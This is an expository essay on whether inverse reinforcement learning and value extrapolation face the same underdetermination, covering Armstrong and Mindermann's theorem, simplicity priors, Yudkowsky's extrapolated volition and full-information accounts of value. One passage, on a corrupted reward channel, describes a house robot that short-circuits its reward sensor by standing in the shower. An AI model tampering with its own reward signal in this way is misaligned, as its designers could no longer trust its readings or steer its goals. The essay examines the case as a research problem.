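# Idealization conditions and rationality assumptions: whether inferring values and extrapolating them face the same underdetermination

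## Two ways of finding out what a person values

Inverse reinforcement learning and value extrapolation are two ways to state what a person values precisely enough that someone else, or a machine, could act on it. In inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an observer records what a person does and infers the goals that would explain it. Extrapolation comes from moral philosophy and early writing on AI safety. Its proponents imagine the person better informed or more thoughtful than they are now, and treat what that improved person would want as what the person values.

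Both approaches exist because behaviour, taken literally, is a poor guide to what a person values. People misjudge odds, give in to temptation and forget what they meant to do. A helper who copied a person's choices would copy these mistakes too. To avoid that, the helper has to know which choices were mistakes, and a record of choices does not show this.

### From behaviour to values

The formal work takes place in a simplified world, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person in such a world with three objects. The *policy*, π, is a complete account of what the person does in every situation they could face. The *reward function*, R, is a numerical statement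 of how much they value each state or action. Between these stands the *planner*, p, the function that turns a reward function into a policy. All the person's skill, bias and error belong to the planner. One equation connects the three:

p(R) = π

A planner and a reward function that together satisfy the equation for a given policy are a *decomposition* of that policy. If a father loses every game of chess to his small daughter, his policy has at least two decompositions, because he may be a weak player who wants to win or a strong player who wants her to win.

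In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies the rewards (in chess, 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) and the machine finds a policy that collects as much reward as it can. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from the policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated the problem formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of, which estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on the result improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

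For some purposes, the inferred reward need not be the person's real one. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an engineer who wants a robot to imitate a demonstrator can use any reward function that helps with the imitation. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah considers the harder goal of finding a function that captures what people care about, so that a machine could pursue it better than they do. Shah grants the learner unlimited computing power and lets it put a person into any simulated environment, with false memories, to see what they do. The learner would still need a good model of the mistakes people make.

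That model is the planner, and in p(R) = π the observer sees at most π. The simplest approach, which Ng and Russell took, is to assume that the planner is perfect. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward a person can expect from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Under the assumption of *optimal choice*, the person always takes an action with the highest Q. But people make mistakes, and an observer who assumes optimal choice has to interpret every mistake as a preference.

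Most researchers therefore allow for noise. A *Boltzmann-rational* person, also called noisily rational, may take any action, but takes better ones more often:

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b)), where the sum runs over every available action b

The number β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for them. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows their behaviour approaches optimal choice.

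A driver has two ways home, a coast road worth 2 to her and a motorway worth 1. With β = 1, she takes the coast road with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73 per cent. With β = 3, the figure is 95 per cent. Now suppose an observer counts 73 coast-road trips in a hundred and wants to infer her values. If he assumes β = 1, he concludes that the coast road is worth one unit more to her than the motorway, but if he assumes β = 0.5, he gets a difference of two units. The trips determine only the product of β and the difference in value, so he has to get β from another source.

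The other 27 trips can be explained in two ways. Rawat and Rust compare inverse reinforcement learning with dynamic discrete choice, a field of econometrics that arrived at much the same mathematics. Economists in that field assume that the driver always takes the road that is best for her at the time, for reasons the observer cannot see, such as a sick child in the back seat. The earliest Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning treats the 27 trips as errors. For a one-off choice like this one, both explanations lead to the same formula, so counting trips cannot distinguish a driver who errs 27 times in a hundred from one who never errs. The difference hardly matters to somebody who only wants to predict traffic, but it matters a good deal to somebody who wants to help her.

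Skalse and Abate list one more standard model, maximal causal entropy, in which the person maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. They offer a rough justification: people with limited powers may avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin, such as a slightly faster train journey with several tight connections. But they hold that no simple model will capture how people act, and the evidence that human errors are systematic supports them. Most algorithms assume, for example, that people discount the future at a constant rate, whereas many people will take a smaller reward today over a larger one tomorrow but reverse the preference when both are pushed back a month. If the driver means to take the coast road but turns onto the motorway every evening out of habit, a Boltzmann observer will conclude that she likes the motorway. The formula also doesn't describe somebody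 who is still finding out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats it as a model of failure to optimize, not of learning. Any such gap between the assumed planner and the real one is called *misspecification*. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still found relatively little work on how to infer the rewards of people whose rationality is limited.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative* because it concerns what counts as rational or valuable, and we cannot get it from observation alone. They also proved that without such an assumption, behaviour does not rule out any reward function.

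### From a person to their improved wishes

The best-known extrapolation proposal began as a plan for what a superintelligent machine should aim at. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B.

In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's *decision* is box A and his *volition* is box B. A friend who knows the diamond is in box B but hands over box A has done what Fred asked without helping him. Yudkowsky describes what went wrong in four ways. Fred will be disappointed; he will look back and wish he had chosen B; he wanted the box with the diamond all along; and he would have chosen B if he had known the one fact he lacked. All four descriptions point to the same box, which is largely why the case feels so easy. In other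 cases, some of the descriptions can apply without the others. A man who never learns that his business partner is cheating him feels neither disappointment nor regret, though he would have chosen another partner had he known.

Answering harder questions takes more than learning one missing fact. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and Yudkowsky expects that his answer would depend on how those years went.

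The helper therefore needs an *extrapolation procedure*, a rule that takes a description of a person, perhaps a full readout of their brain, and returns the values they would have under chosen conditions. Yudkowsky calls this a "dynamic" and warns that the label guarantees nothing. It could also be applied to a process that imagines a person, Fred, replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. Fred would presumably object, but someone would still have to write the rule that counts his objection and ignores the leaves.

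Yudkowsky's formula for humanity as a whole is what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". Each phrase is an *idealization condition*, a way one imagines a person improved before asking what they want. Each condition leaves some settings open, such as which facts the person learns, in what order, how much they think, and where to stop. These settings are the *idealization parameters*.

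The condition "knew more" solves the case of the boxes by adding a single fact. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, gives a similar example in which a friend asks for orange juice but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because your friend would ask for it if they could see the shelf. The condition can also add much more knowledge. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a restatement of the proposal, the imagined humans know everything the AI knows. There are many possible stopping points between one added fact and everything a superintelligence knows, and a person's wants might change more than once along the way.

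Yudkowsky illustrates "thought faster" with somebody who plans to reach a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week of thought would find and prefer a neat solution with three ropes and a teddy bear. The phrase also covers thinking better, with more neurons or more computing power. One setting is therefore the amount of thought, such as a week or a thousand years, and another is which arguments the person meets. Arbital excludes arguments that "hack" the brain, such as a rotating spiral pattern that changes a person's mind without giving them any reason. Applying this exclusion requires a standard that separates valid arguments from merely effective ones, and Arbital suggests using the standard that the person would endorse.

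Yudkowsky illustrates "the people we wished we were" with another example about Fred. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalization of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. An extrapolated Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The settings here are which of Fred's wishes about himself count and how far to carry them out. If Fred wished he were more ruthless, the same procedure would give a different result.

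Yudkowsky includes the last of the four conditions, growing up together, because people do not form their values alone. He does not want to extrapolate the person you would become by making every decision in a padded cell. But the extrapolation then has to specify whose company you keep and for how long, and he allows that some social influences may not be worth including, such as the most appealing possible trash-talk television show.

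Extrapolating a person's values also requires choosing how far to extrapolate. Yudkowsky uses *distance* for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. At short distance they would readily agree; at medium distance they would first need long education and argument; at long distance they would find the result incomprehensible. He also describes two ways an extrapolation can go badly. *Spread* is unpredictability in the outcome, and *muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone won't want a banana if they get one but will complain if they don't. He calls all three terms ad hoc.

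The rest of the formula deals with combining and revising the results. Wishes count where they "cohere rather than interfere", which is not decided by simple majority. A strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60 per cent. Under the closing words, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted", people's own wishes would govern the procedure and could even replace it. Yudkowsky does not claim that this removes the need to choose settings, since a procedure has to be running before it can find out how people would like it to run. He accepts that different reasonable starting points may lead to different stable end points, and he was prepared to live with that if the resulting world was a good one to live in.

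### Whether the missing piece is the same

An observer who sees Fred reach for box A, and assumes that he chooses optimally between boxes, infers that he values box A. If the observer instead models Fred as falsely believing that the diamond is in box A, the observer infers that he values the diamond, which is in box B. A friend who extrapolates Fred's values asks what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was, and arrives at box B. The two methods agree here, but that doesn't show that they always will.

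In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader suggested first finding out how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then learning their values only from lives that go that way. Shah answered that this was another model of mistakes, one that assumes people may be mistaken in anything they do except what they say about how they want their lives to go. The reader called this description "a bit of a stretch", since they were almost certainly mistaken about how they wanted their own life to go as well. Shah agreed that the assumption was false as stated, and that talking about mistakes leaves out some useful ways of thinking about the problem.

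Both methods seem to rely on a standard of competence. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations, describes coherent extrapolated volition as a move away from revealed preference and observes that the words "if we knew more, thought faster" already presuppose accuracy and competence. An observer who assumes a planner also presupposes something about competence, but that assumption concerns how a person actually chooses, while the extrapolator's settings concern a person who will probably never exist. The facts about Fred do not obviously supply either the assumption or the settings, which leaves open whether both methods are missing the same thing.

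The answer depends partly on what kind of gap each one is. *Underdetermination* means that there is a fact but the evidence fits several answers. For example, the diamond is already in one of the boxes before anyone opens them, but what Fred has seen fits both. *Indeterminacy* means that several answers fit and no further fact makes one of them right, as with the exact number of grains that makes a heap. Mere *sensitivity* to a setting means that the answer changes with the setting, as the time a journey takes changes with the speed, while each setting still has its own correct answer. More evidence can remove underdetermination but not indeterminacy, and sensitivity may require only saying which setting one means.

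## Why behaviour alone cannot fix a person's values

In inverse reinforcement learning, more evidence removes some of the ambiguity. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell noted that many reward functions fit any one policy, a problem they called "degeneracy". Their rule of thumb was to consider the rewards that would make the observed policy optimal and choose one under which it beats other policies by a wide margin. This gives an answer but doesn't show that it is the right one. Later researchers found that an observer who knows how the person plans can narrow down the reward further by watching them in new situations.

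### Ambiguities that more observation removes

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of ambiguity, the first of which they call *representational*. If every reward doubles, or the reward in every state rises by one unit, the person has no reason to act differently, so behaviour cannot reveal the change. This ambiguity is harmless, like the choice between counting money in cents or dollars. Amin and Singh also classify as representational the ambiguity created by a reward function that gives every state the same value. A person with this reward function cares about nothing, so any behaviour is optimal. No experiment can therefore rule the function out, and Amin and Singh set it aside.

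They call the second source *experimental*. Suppose an agent in a grid of squares always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through y whenever this adds no steps. Both explanations fit its behaviour in the original grid. After the observer moves the walls, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another layout, the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, so the observer can infer how the two values compare.

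Amin and Singh then let the observer design the whole world. The agent first chooses between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, until the observer has found the best and worst states. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The observer raises α if the agent gambles and lowers α if it stays, until the agent is almost indifferent. If the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1, an agent that is indifferent at α = 0.3 values the state at 0.7. The observer can test all the states at the same time, so the number of environments needed grows very slowly with the number of states. About 27 are enough for a thousand states and an error of at most 1 per cent.

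Agents who choose noisily leave a similar gap, which Rawat and Rust explain by counting. If a driver passes ten junctions with three roads each, her policy consists of 20 independent probabilities, two for each junction. But there are 30 rewards to find, so different rewards can produce the same policy. For example, her choices would stay the same if she received a bonus for reaching a junction and lost it, adjusted for the delay, when she left. A second environment usually closes this gap too. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two environments fix the reward function up to a constant, provided that they differ suitably in the effects of actions or in how much the agent discounts the future.

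All these results depend on knowing the planner. Amin and Singh's agent chooses optimally, and the agents in the 2021 proof maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness. An agent that always does what is worst for it would behave, in every environment, exactly like an optimal agent with the opposite values. Amin and Singh's procedure would find those opposite values to within 1 per cent, and no number of additional environments would reveal the mistake.

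### Any reward function fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can learn without knowing the planner. They assume the observer already knows how the world works and what the person's whole policy is, so further watching could teach the observer nothing.

They prove in Theorem 1 that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The one-line proof takes p to be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. Observing π therefore rules out only the planners that never produce it, and no reward functions.

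Fred's two boxes make a world small enough to list everything in it. Suppose that he values either box A or box B, and that he can take only one. This gives two reward functions and two policies. A planner assigns one of the policies to each of the reward functions, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 planners. Combined with the two reward functions, they make eight pairs:

| Planner | If Fred values A | If Fred values B |
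|---|---|---|
| Competent | takes A | takes B |
| Contrary | takes B | takes A |
| Always A | takes A | takes A |
| Always B | takes B | takes B |

Fred takes A, as four of the eight pairs predict. He values A in two of those pairs and B in the other two, so an observer who began with equal confidence in all eight pairs still thinks it 50 per cent likely that Fred values A. The observer has learned nothing about Fred's values, but has learned something about the planner, since "always B" is now impossible and the probability of "always A" has risen from 25 to 50 per cent.

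The contrary planner describes Yudkowsky's imagined Fred if Fred has mixed up the contents of the boxes, so it is less artificial than it may look.

The same result holds in a larger world. With k reward functions and n policies there are nᵏ planners, and for each reward function, nᵏ⁻¹ of them produce the observed policy. So each reward function appears in an equal share of the planner-reward pairs that fit the observed policy.

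Real observers don't start with equal confidence in every planner. Suppose an observer gives the competent planner a probability of 70 per cent and each of the others 10. When Fred takes A, the probability that he values A rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If the observer had given the 70 per cent to the contrary planner, the same observation would have lowered it to 20 per cent. Fred did the same thing in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the observer assumed. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, the first version of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) suggest that the easiest way to formalize a normative assumption is as a change to the probabilities the observer gives to the pairs before seeing anything.

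In the same version, they discuss an experiment that might seem to contradict the theorem. Owain Evans and colleagues had inferred simulated agents' tastes in restaurants and the faults in their planning fairly well, but their experiment considered only six planners, none of them contrary. Even so, some of their results left open whether an agent's choices were very noisy or it was naive about its own weakness for a nearby doughnut shop. Behaviour can link a statement about the planner to a statement about the reward in this way, so that an observer who is sure of one can work out the other. Rawat and Rust mention research on tennis that goes in the opposite direction, assuming the reward (1 for a win, 0 otherwise) and inferring what the server believes.

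In an informal version of the argument for the AI Alignment Forum, Armstrong gives an example without any perverse planners. A machine keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then keeps pressing a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. We know the machine's entire program, but it fits three different descriptions of what the machine likes. The machine might like the first button and be forced away from it by the switch. It might have preferred the second button all along and be freed to press it. Or the switch might change what the machine likes.

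Armstrong and Mindermann connect their theorem to David Hume's observation that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is. Their version can be put in terms of probability. To judge how well a reward function explains a policy, the observer has to add up the predictions of all the planners, each weighted by its probability:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p)·P(p), where the sum runs over every planner p

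The weights P(p) must come from a source other than the policy. The theorem holds whether or not the remaining pairs include the person's real one.

### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose a helper has to act for Fred anyway. The usual measure of how badly this can go is *regret*, which is the most reward the helper could have obtained minus the reward its policy does obtain, both judged by Fred's real reward function.

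*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a slightly different problem, in which an agent's reward readings may be false. In its example, a house robot gets the highest possible reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. That reading may be false, but it's also possible that the shower is really that good and the reading for baking cakes is false, so the robot risks choosing wrongly whether it stays in the shower or leaves to bake. The paper proves that when the robot can't rule out any pattern of sensor faults, its worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could incur.

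Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same bound to people. The planner replaces the faulty sensor because it stands between the real reward function and what the observer sees. Suppose the box Fred wants is worth 1 and the other is worth −1. A helper who hands over box A has no regret if Fred wants A, but a regret of 2, the worst possible result, if he wants B. A helper who tosses a coin gets 0 on average, and so has an expected regret of 1 whichever box Fred wants, which is the lowest regret any helper can guarantee.

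The general proof uses the fact that a policy earns opposite amounts under R and −R. Its regrets under the two therefore add up to the gap between the best and the worst that any policy can do under R, so at least one of them is at least half that gap. Choosing the R with the widest gap gives the bound. By Theorem 1, both R and −R are still possible after the observer has seen everything the person does.

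*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states, only one of which is valuable. A machine that doesn't know which one is valuable can do no better than alternate between them, and it loses half of the attainable value.

The bound describes a worst case. It shows that the behaviour cannot guarantee a better result, not that helpers usually do badly. A helper who assumes that Fred is competent may serve him very well. Everitt and colleagues conclude from their own result that, in practice, one should specify exactly how the observed reward relates to the true one. Their later, more encouraging results assume, for example, that the sensor works properly in certain safe places, such as the laboratory where the robot was built.

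### Three decompositions that explain nothing

Many results of this kind, called No Free Lunch theorems, show that learning is impossible without assumptions. People usually get around them by preferring simple explanations. For example, infinitely many curves pass through ten points that lie on a straight line, but people draw the line. Perhaps the simplest planner and reward function that together produce Fred's behaviour would also be the sensible ones. Armstrong writes that he first hoped for something like this.

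The main result of the paper is that simplicity doesn't solve the problem. To show this, Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate decompositions, which anyone can build from any policy π:

- (p_π, 0), the *indifferent planner* with zero reward. This planner returns π whatever the reward function, and the reward is 0 for everything.
- (p_g, R_π), the *greedy planner* with a reward for following the policy. The greedy planner takes whichever action pays most at once. R_π pays 1 for the action that π prescribes in each state, and 0 for any other.
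- (−p_g, −R_π), the *anti-greedy planner* with the opposite reward. This planner takes whichever action pays least at once. The reward is −1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for any other.

All three fit Fred, whose policy is to take box A. The indifferent planner returns "take A" whatever the reward is. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest reward, so it returns "take A" when the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest reward, so it returns "take A" when the reward is −1 for A and 0 for B.

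The second pair looks sensible when there is only one choice to explain, because it just means that Fred wants box A and takes it. It looks less sensible over a whole day. If Fred puts salt in his coffee instead of sugar, R_π assigns a reward of 1 to adding the salt. Every slip counts as something he wanted for its own sake, and he never does one thing for the sake of another. Under the first pair, Fred wants nothing, and under the third, he always does what he dislikes.

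The three pairs make identical predictions, but a machine that acted on them would treat Fred differently depending on which one it used. With the zero reward, it would have no reason to do anything for him. With R_π, its goal would be for him to keep doing exactly what he already does, salt included, and with −R_π it would try to stop him.

### Why simplicity does not single out the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. A million repetitions of the letter A are simple because a one-line program can print them, while a million random letters are complex because the program has to contain them all. An observer who prefers simple explanations gives more probability to pairs with shorter programs, typically halving the probability for each extra bit of program length.

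No pair that fits Fred can be much simpler than his policy, because a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function is enough to produce the policy. The degenerate pairs can't be much more complex than the policy, because each consists of the policy and a few more lines of code. Suppose that the shortest program for everything Fred would ever do is a billion bits long, and that the instruction and the extra code are each at most 500 bits long. Then the degenerate pairs are within 1,000 bits of the simplest pair that fits him.

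The paper makes this exact with six basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or attaching a zero reward to a planner. Chains of these operations turn any pair that fits the policy into each of the three degenerate ones. A programming language is *c-reasonable* if none of these chains, nor a change of sign in both parts of a pair, lengthens the shortest program by more than c bits. In such a language, converting the simplest pair that fits Fred into a degenerate pair adds at most c bits, so the degenerate pair is within c bits of the minimum (Proposition 7).

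A similar argument applies to opposite values. Let (p, R) be a reasonable description of Fred, with his real wants and his real mistakes. Define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as if it were its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the pair (−p, −R) fits Fred's behaviour exactly as well as (p, R). In this second description, Fred wants everything he actually tries to avoid, but his systematic mistakes keep leading him to what the real Fred likes. Changing both signs adds at most c bits, and changing them again restores the original pair, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c bits.

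A few bits can still matter, because under the halving rule a pair that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as probable as the other. But which pair is shorter depends on how the programming language is set up. An instruction to search for the highest value is as short as an instruction to search for the lowest, and giving good things positive numbers is only a convention. An observer who relied on the difference in length would therefore be inferring Fred's values from the choice of notation.

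It is a further claim that the reasonable pair is *more* complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it, and the published paper labels it a conjecture. In the first version, they compare the immediate reward of what the person does in each state with the highest immediate reward available there:

B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max R(s, a), where the maximum is over every available action a

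B is 0 in every state for the first two degenerate pairs and −1 in every state for the third. For a reasonable pair, B is a long, irregular list of values. It is negative when Fred reaches for the wrong box or sensibly goes to the dentist, and 0 when he eats what he likes. One can compute both Fred's behaviour and B from the reasonable pair. If B is complex even given Fred's behaviour, the reasonable pair must be longer than the degenerate ones.

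A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission to NeurIPS 2018, a machine learning conference, objected that they had not justified that last assumption, but found their reply convincing. The assumption is still open to doubt. Fred's behaviour has causes, and the shortest program for it might work by representing what he wants and where he goes wrong. Extracting the catalogue from that program would then take little extra code. Nobody has found a simple way to extract it, which counts against this possibility, but we also don't have the shortest program for a human being to extract it from.

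If the conjecture is true and the reasonable pair is a million bits longer than the degenerate ones, a preference for simplicity almost rules it out. If the conjecture is false, the reasonable pair may be among the simplest, but its opposite and the three degenerate pairs will be too, so simplicity alone still cannot identify it.

All of this depends on the choice of programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, and add that what makes a language reasonable is an old open problem. They answer that any ordinary language can express the basic operations briefly. Finding the best action, for example, takes little more than a loop and a comparison. The same reviewer had complained that nothing in the submitted version limited the size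 of the constant c. In the published version, a reasonable language is one whose c "we feel is intuitively low enough", so the definition still relies on judgement. But to design a language that favours the reasonable pair, someone would already have to know which pair that was.

Program length might also be the wrong measure, because a short program can be slow. The greedy planner apparently has to compute Fred's policy a hundred times to find out which of a hundred possible actions R_π rewards. An appendix therefore considers measures that add running time to length. The indifferent planner still scores well on these, since it runs the policy once and ignores the reward. The greedy planner can too, if it may read the program that computes the reward. It can then detect that the program only checks actions against π, and run π once.

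Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because every degenerate pair has one part that is almost empty. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow a combination that uses the indifferent pair for some situations in Fred's life and the greedy pair for the rest. Machine learning engineers have many other ways to favour simple solutions. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal version, regards the proof as suggestive about those but not as covering them.

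### Whether the result is trivial

The theorem's proof is trivial, as its authors say, and the argument about simplicity may seem to prove too much. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by one of the two authors, makes a comparison with physics. No experiment could favour general relativity over the theory that tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. But physicists lose nothing, since both theories make the same predictions.

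A machine that serves somebody's values, by contrast, uses only the reward function and not the planner. A reader of the essay gave two examples. If someone drinks coffee every morning, we might decide that they would rather not but can't wake up without it, and a machine would then help them drink less. But we could also decide that people want heroin and that not trying it is their mistake, since those who do try it behave as if they wanted more. Each account fits what people do, given a suitable planner, but hardly anyone would want a machine to act on the second.

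Physicists can also watch the same laws operate from many different starting conditions, which lets them separate the effects of the laws from the effects of the conditions. Observers of people lack this kind of evidence, because nobody can watch Fred's planner operate on different values.

A reader commenting on Armstrong's informal version raised a more practical objection. The reader accepted that learning values requires assumptions, but thought that we have "plenty of natural assumptions to choose from". That morning the reader had picked up a knife in the kitchen and made a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves instead. A reward function that favours the stabbing is surely wrong, as is one that is indifferent between the two. The reader suggested that a few such examples would remove most of the dangerous candidates.

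Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He argued that adding enough examples to exclude them all would amount to writing out the right reward function by hand. The reader did not accept this, and suspected that the examples would generalize. They agreed that a few obvious constraints exclude all the degenerate cases in Armstrong's post, but disagreed about whether a few are enough to exclude every wrong reward function.

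The sandwich example does not refute Theorem 1. It counts against the strange reward functions only if we assume something about the planner, namely that making the sandwich was not a mistake. The reader was disputing how hard such assumptions are to justify, which the theorem does not address.

People infer each other's wants all the time, seemingly without effort, and usually well enough to live together. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people also judge one another to be irrational, and that these judgements often agree. They conclude that people must already share normative assumptions, since behaviour alone could not have produced that agreement.

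## Why a person's present state alone cannot fix their idealized values

An observer of behaviour sees only what Fred does. Someone extrapolating his values may have much more information, up to the complete readout of his brain that Yudkowsky allows. That readout might show where Fred believes the diamond is and how much he hates Steve, but it would not determine which changes to Fred count as improvements.

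### Any values from any person

As a function, an extrapolation procedure E takes a description of a person, d, to a set of values, v:

E(d) = v

For every d and every v, some E satisfies this equation, because E can be the constant function that returns v for any description. This result is the counterpart of Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1, whose proof similarly uses an indifferent planner, one whose output does not depend on the reward function.

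Facts about Fred do not rule out extrapolation procedures in the way that his choice of box A ruled out the planner that always takes B. They may determine what he would want after a week of thought, which is what one such procedure returns, but they do not determine whether to use that procedure.

Agreement about other people doesn't help much either. Suppose there are ten people, including Fred, and four possible sets of values. A procedure assigns one set to each person, so there are about a million (4¹⁰) possible procedures. If everyone agreed on the right answer for the other nine people, four procedures would remain, one for each possible answer about Fred. To infer his answer from the other nine, one has to assume that he resembles those people in the respects that matter.

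The obvious requirement that a procedure depend on the person excludes little, as Yudkowsky's potted plant shows. We can make the waving of its leaves depend on Fred by putting the plant wherever he is standing, so that the local wind moves it. But whoever writes the code decides whether a wave to the west means that Fred wants peace or war.

Requiring instead that the procedure start from Fred's own brain and alter it by ordinary causes would rule out only values that no brain could hold. Head injuries, brainwashing and surgery all meet this requirement, and all can change what a person cares about. A surgeon with unlimited skill could turn the same Fred into a saint or into someone who cares only about collecting gravel.

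A description of a person's present state doesn't tell us which changes to that person would count as improvements. For example, we wouldn't extrapolate someone's values by hitting them on the head, because we don't regard a blow to the head as an improvement, but that is a normative assumption that the description doesn't supply. The person's brain presumably contains their own horror of brainwashing, and we could let them choose the conditions under which their values are extrapolated. But deciding to do that is also a choice of procedure, and the description doesn't make that choice for us.

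### What simplicity would favour

A preference for simple explanations works differently here than in reward inference. In reward inference, every pair of planner and reward function had to satisfy p(R) = π, so none could be much simpler than Fred's policy. An extrapolation procedure has no such constraint, so the shortest procedures are constants, such as "return zero for everything", which take only a few bits to write down. Armstrong and Mindermann could only conjecture that the reasonable pair is longer than the degenerate ones, but in an ordinary programming language a constant is plainly shorter than a procedure that simulates a person thinking.

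Another very short procedure is to leave the person as they are. If the description lists Fred's wants, the procedure only has to copy the list, including his hatred of Steve. If the description is a brain readout, the procedure first has to find his wants in it, which brings back the problem of the planner. Leaving the person as they are is less absurd than returning a constant, and the philosopher David Enoch has asked why anyone who bases value on desire should go beyond a person's actual wants. But the procedure's shortness is not a reason to choose it, because returning a constant is even shorter.

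Simplicity also does not help to choose between serious proposals. A procedure might simulate Fred thinking for some number of days and then ask him what he wants. The simulation takes up most of the program and is the same for every duration. Any number of days up to a million can be written in about twenty bits, and round numbers need fewer. The rule that halves the probability for each extra bit could still make a round number far more probable than its neighbours, even though its roundness has nothing to do with Fred.

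### Full information as the standard

Many philosophers have tried to narrow the class by allowing mainly improvements in knowledge. On a *full-information account*, what is good for a person is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts about their options, including what it would be like to live with each. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among those who developed or endorsed such accounts.

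In a 1979 book, Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which the person holds every relevant and available fact vividly in mind, reasons without logical mistakes, and sees which desires remain. Brandt meant this to be "value-free reflection", in which nobody tells the person what to want. For example, a woman who dislikes all dogs because one bit her when she was four might lose that dislike once she has fully taken in how few dogs bite.

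In Railton's 1986 version, a person's idealized self advises his actual self. On this view, a person's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he were fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances, and made no errors in reasoning. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels unwell and wants milk. A fully informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help and would want the real Lonnie to want them.

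The extra step from wanting to "wanting himself to want" handles cases where the fully informed self lacks a desire that the real person should have. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of somebody who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. Their fully informed self already knows the time, so doesn't want to look it up, but would advise the real person to do so.

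Sobel argues that knowledge is the improvement that counts because a desire based on a false picture of something is not really a desire for the thing itself. A person who desperately wants to marry a high school sweetheart, unaware that the two are incompatible, wants a marriage they could not have. Information corrects the picture, and we can see why that matters without knowing in advance which answer the procedure ought to give. This is a good reason to exclude the blow to the head, which does not improve Fred's understanding of anything.

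A person's present state does not determine how much information their idealized version should have. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, while David Lewis required accurate powers of imagination. Under either condition, a man about to drink petrol that he takes for gin would no longer want to drink it. But the conditions can give different results in Sobel's example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if they tried it. This person may have no false beliefs about pineapple, so Williams's condition would leave them indifferent, whereas accurately imagining the taste would make them want it. Sobel's reason for idealizing favours Lewis's condition here.

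A deeper difficulty, which goes back to Hume, is that information may not settle what to want for its own sake. Lonnie's case is easy because he already wants to be well, and the information only shows him the means. But a woman choosing between a post abroad and looking after her father could know exactly how each life would go and what every day of it would feel like, and still have to decide which matters more to her. If some of the facts couldn't settle that for her, it is hard to see why the rest would.

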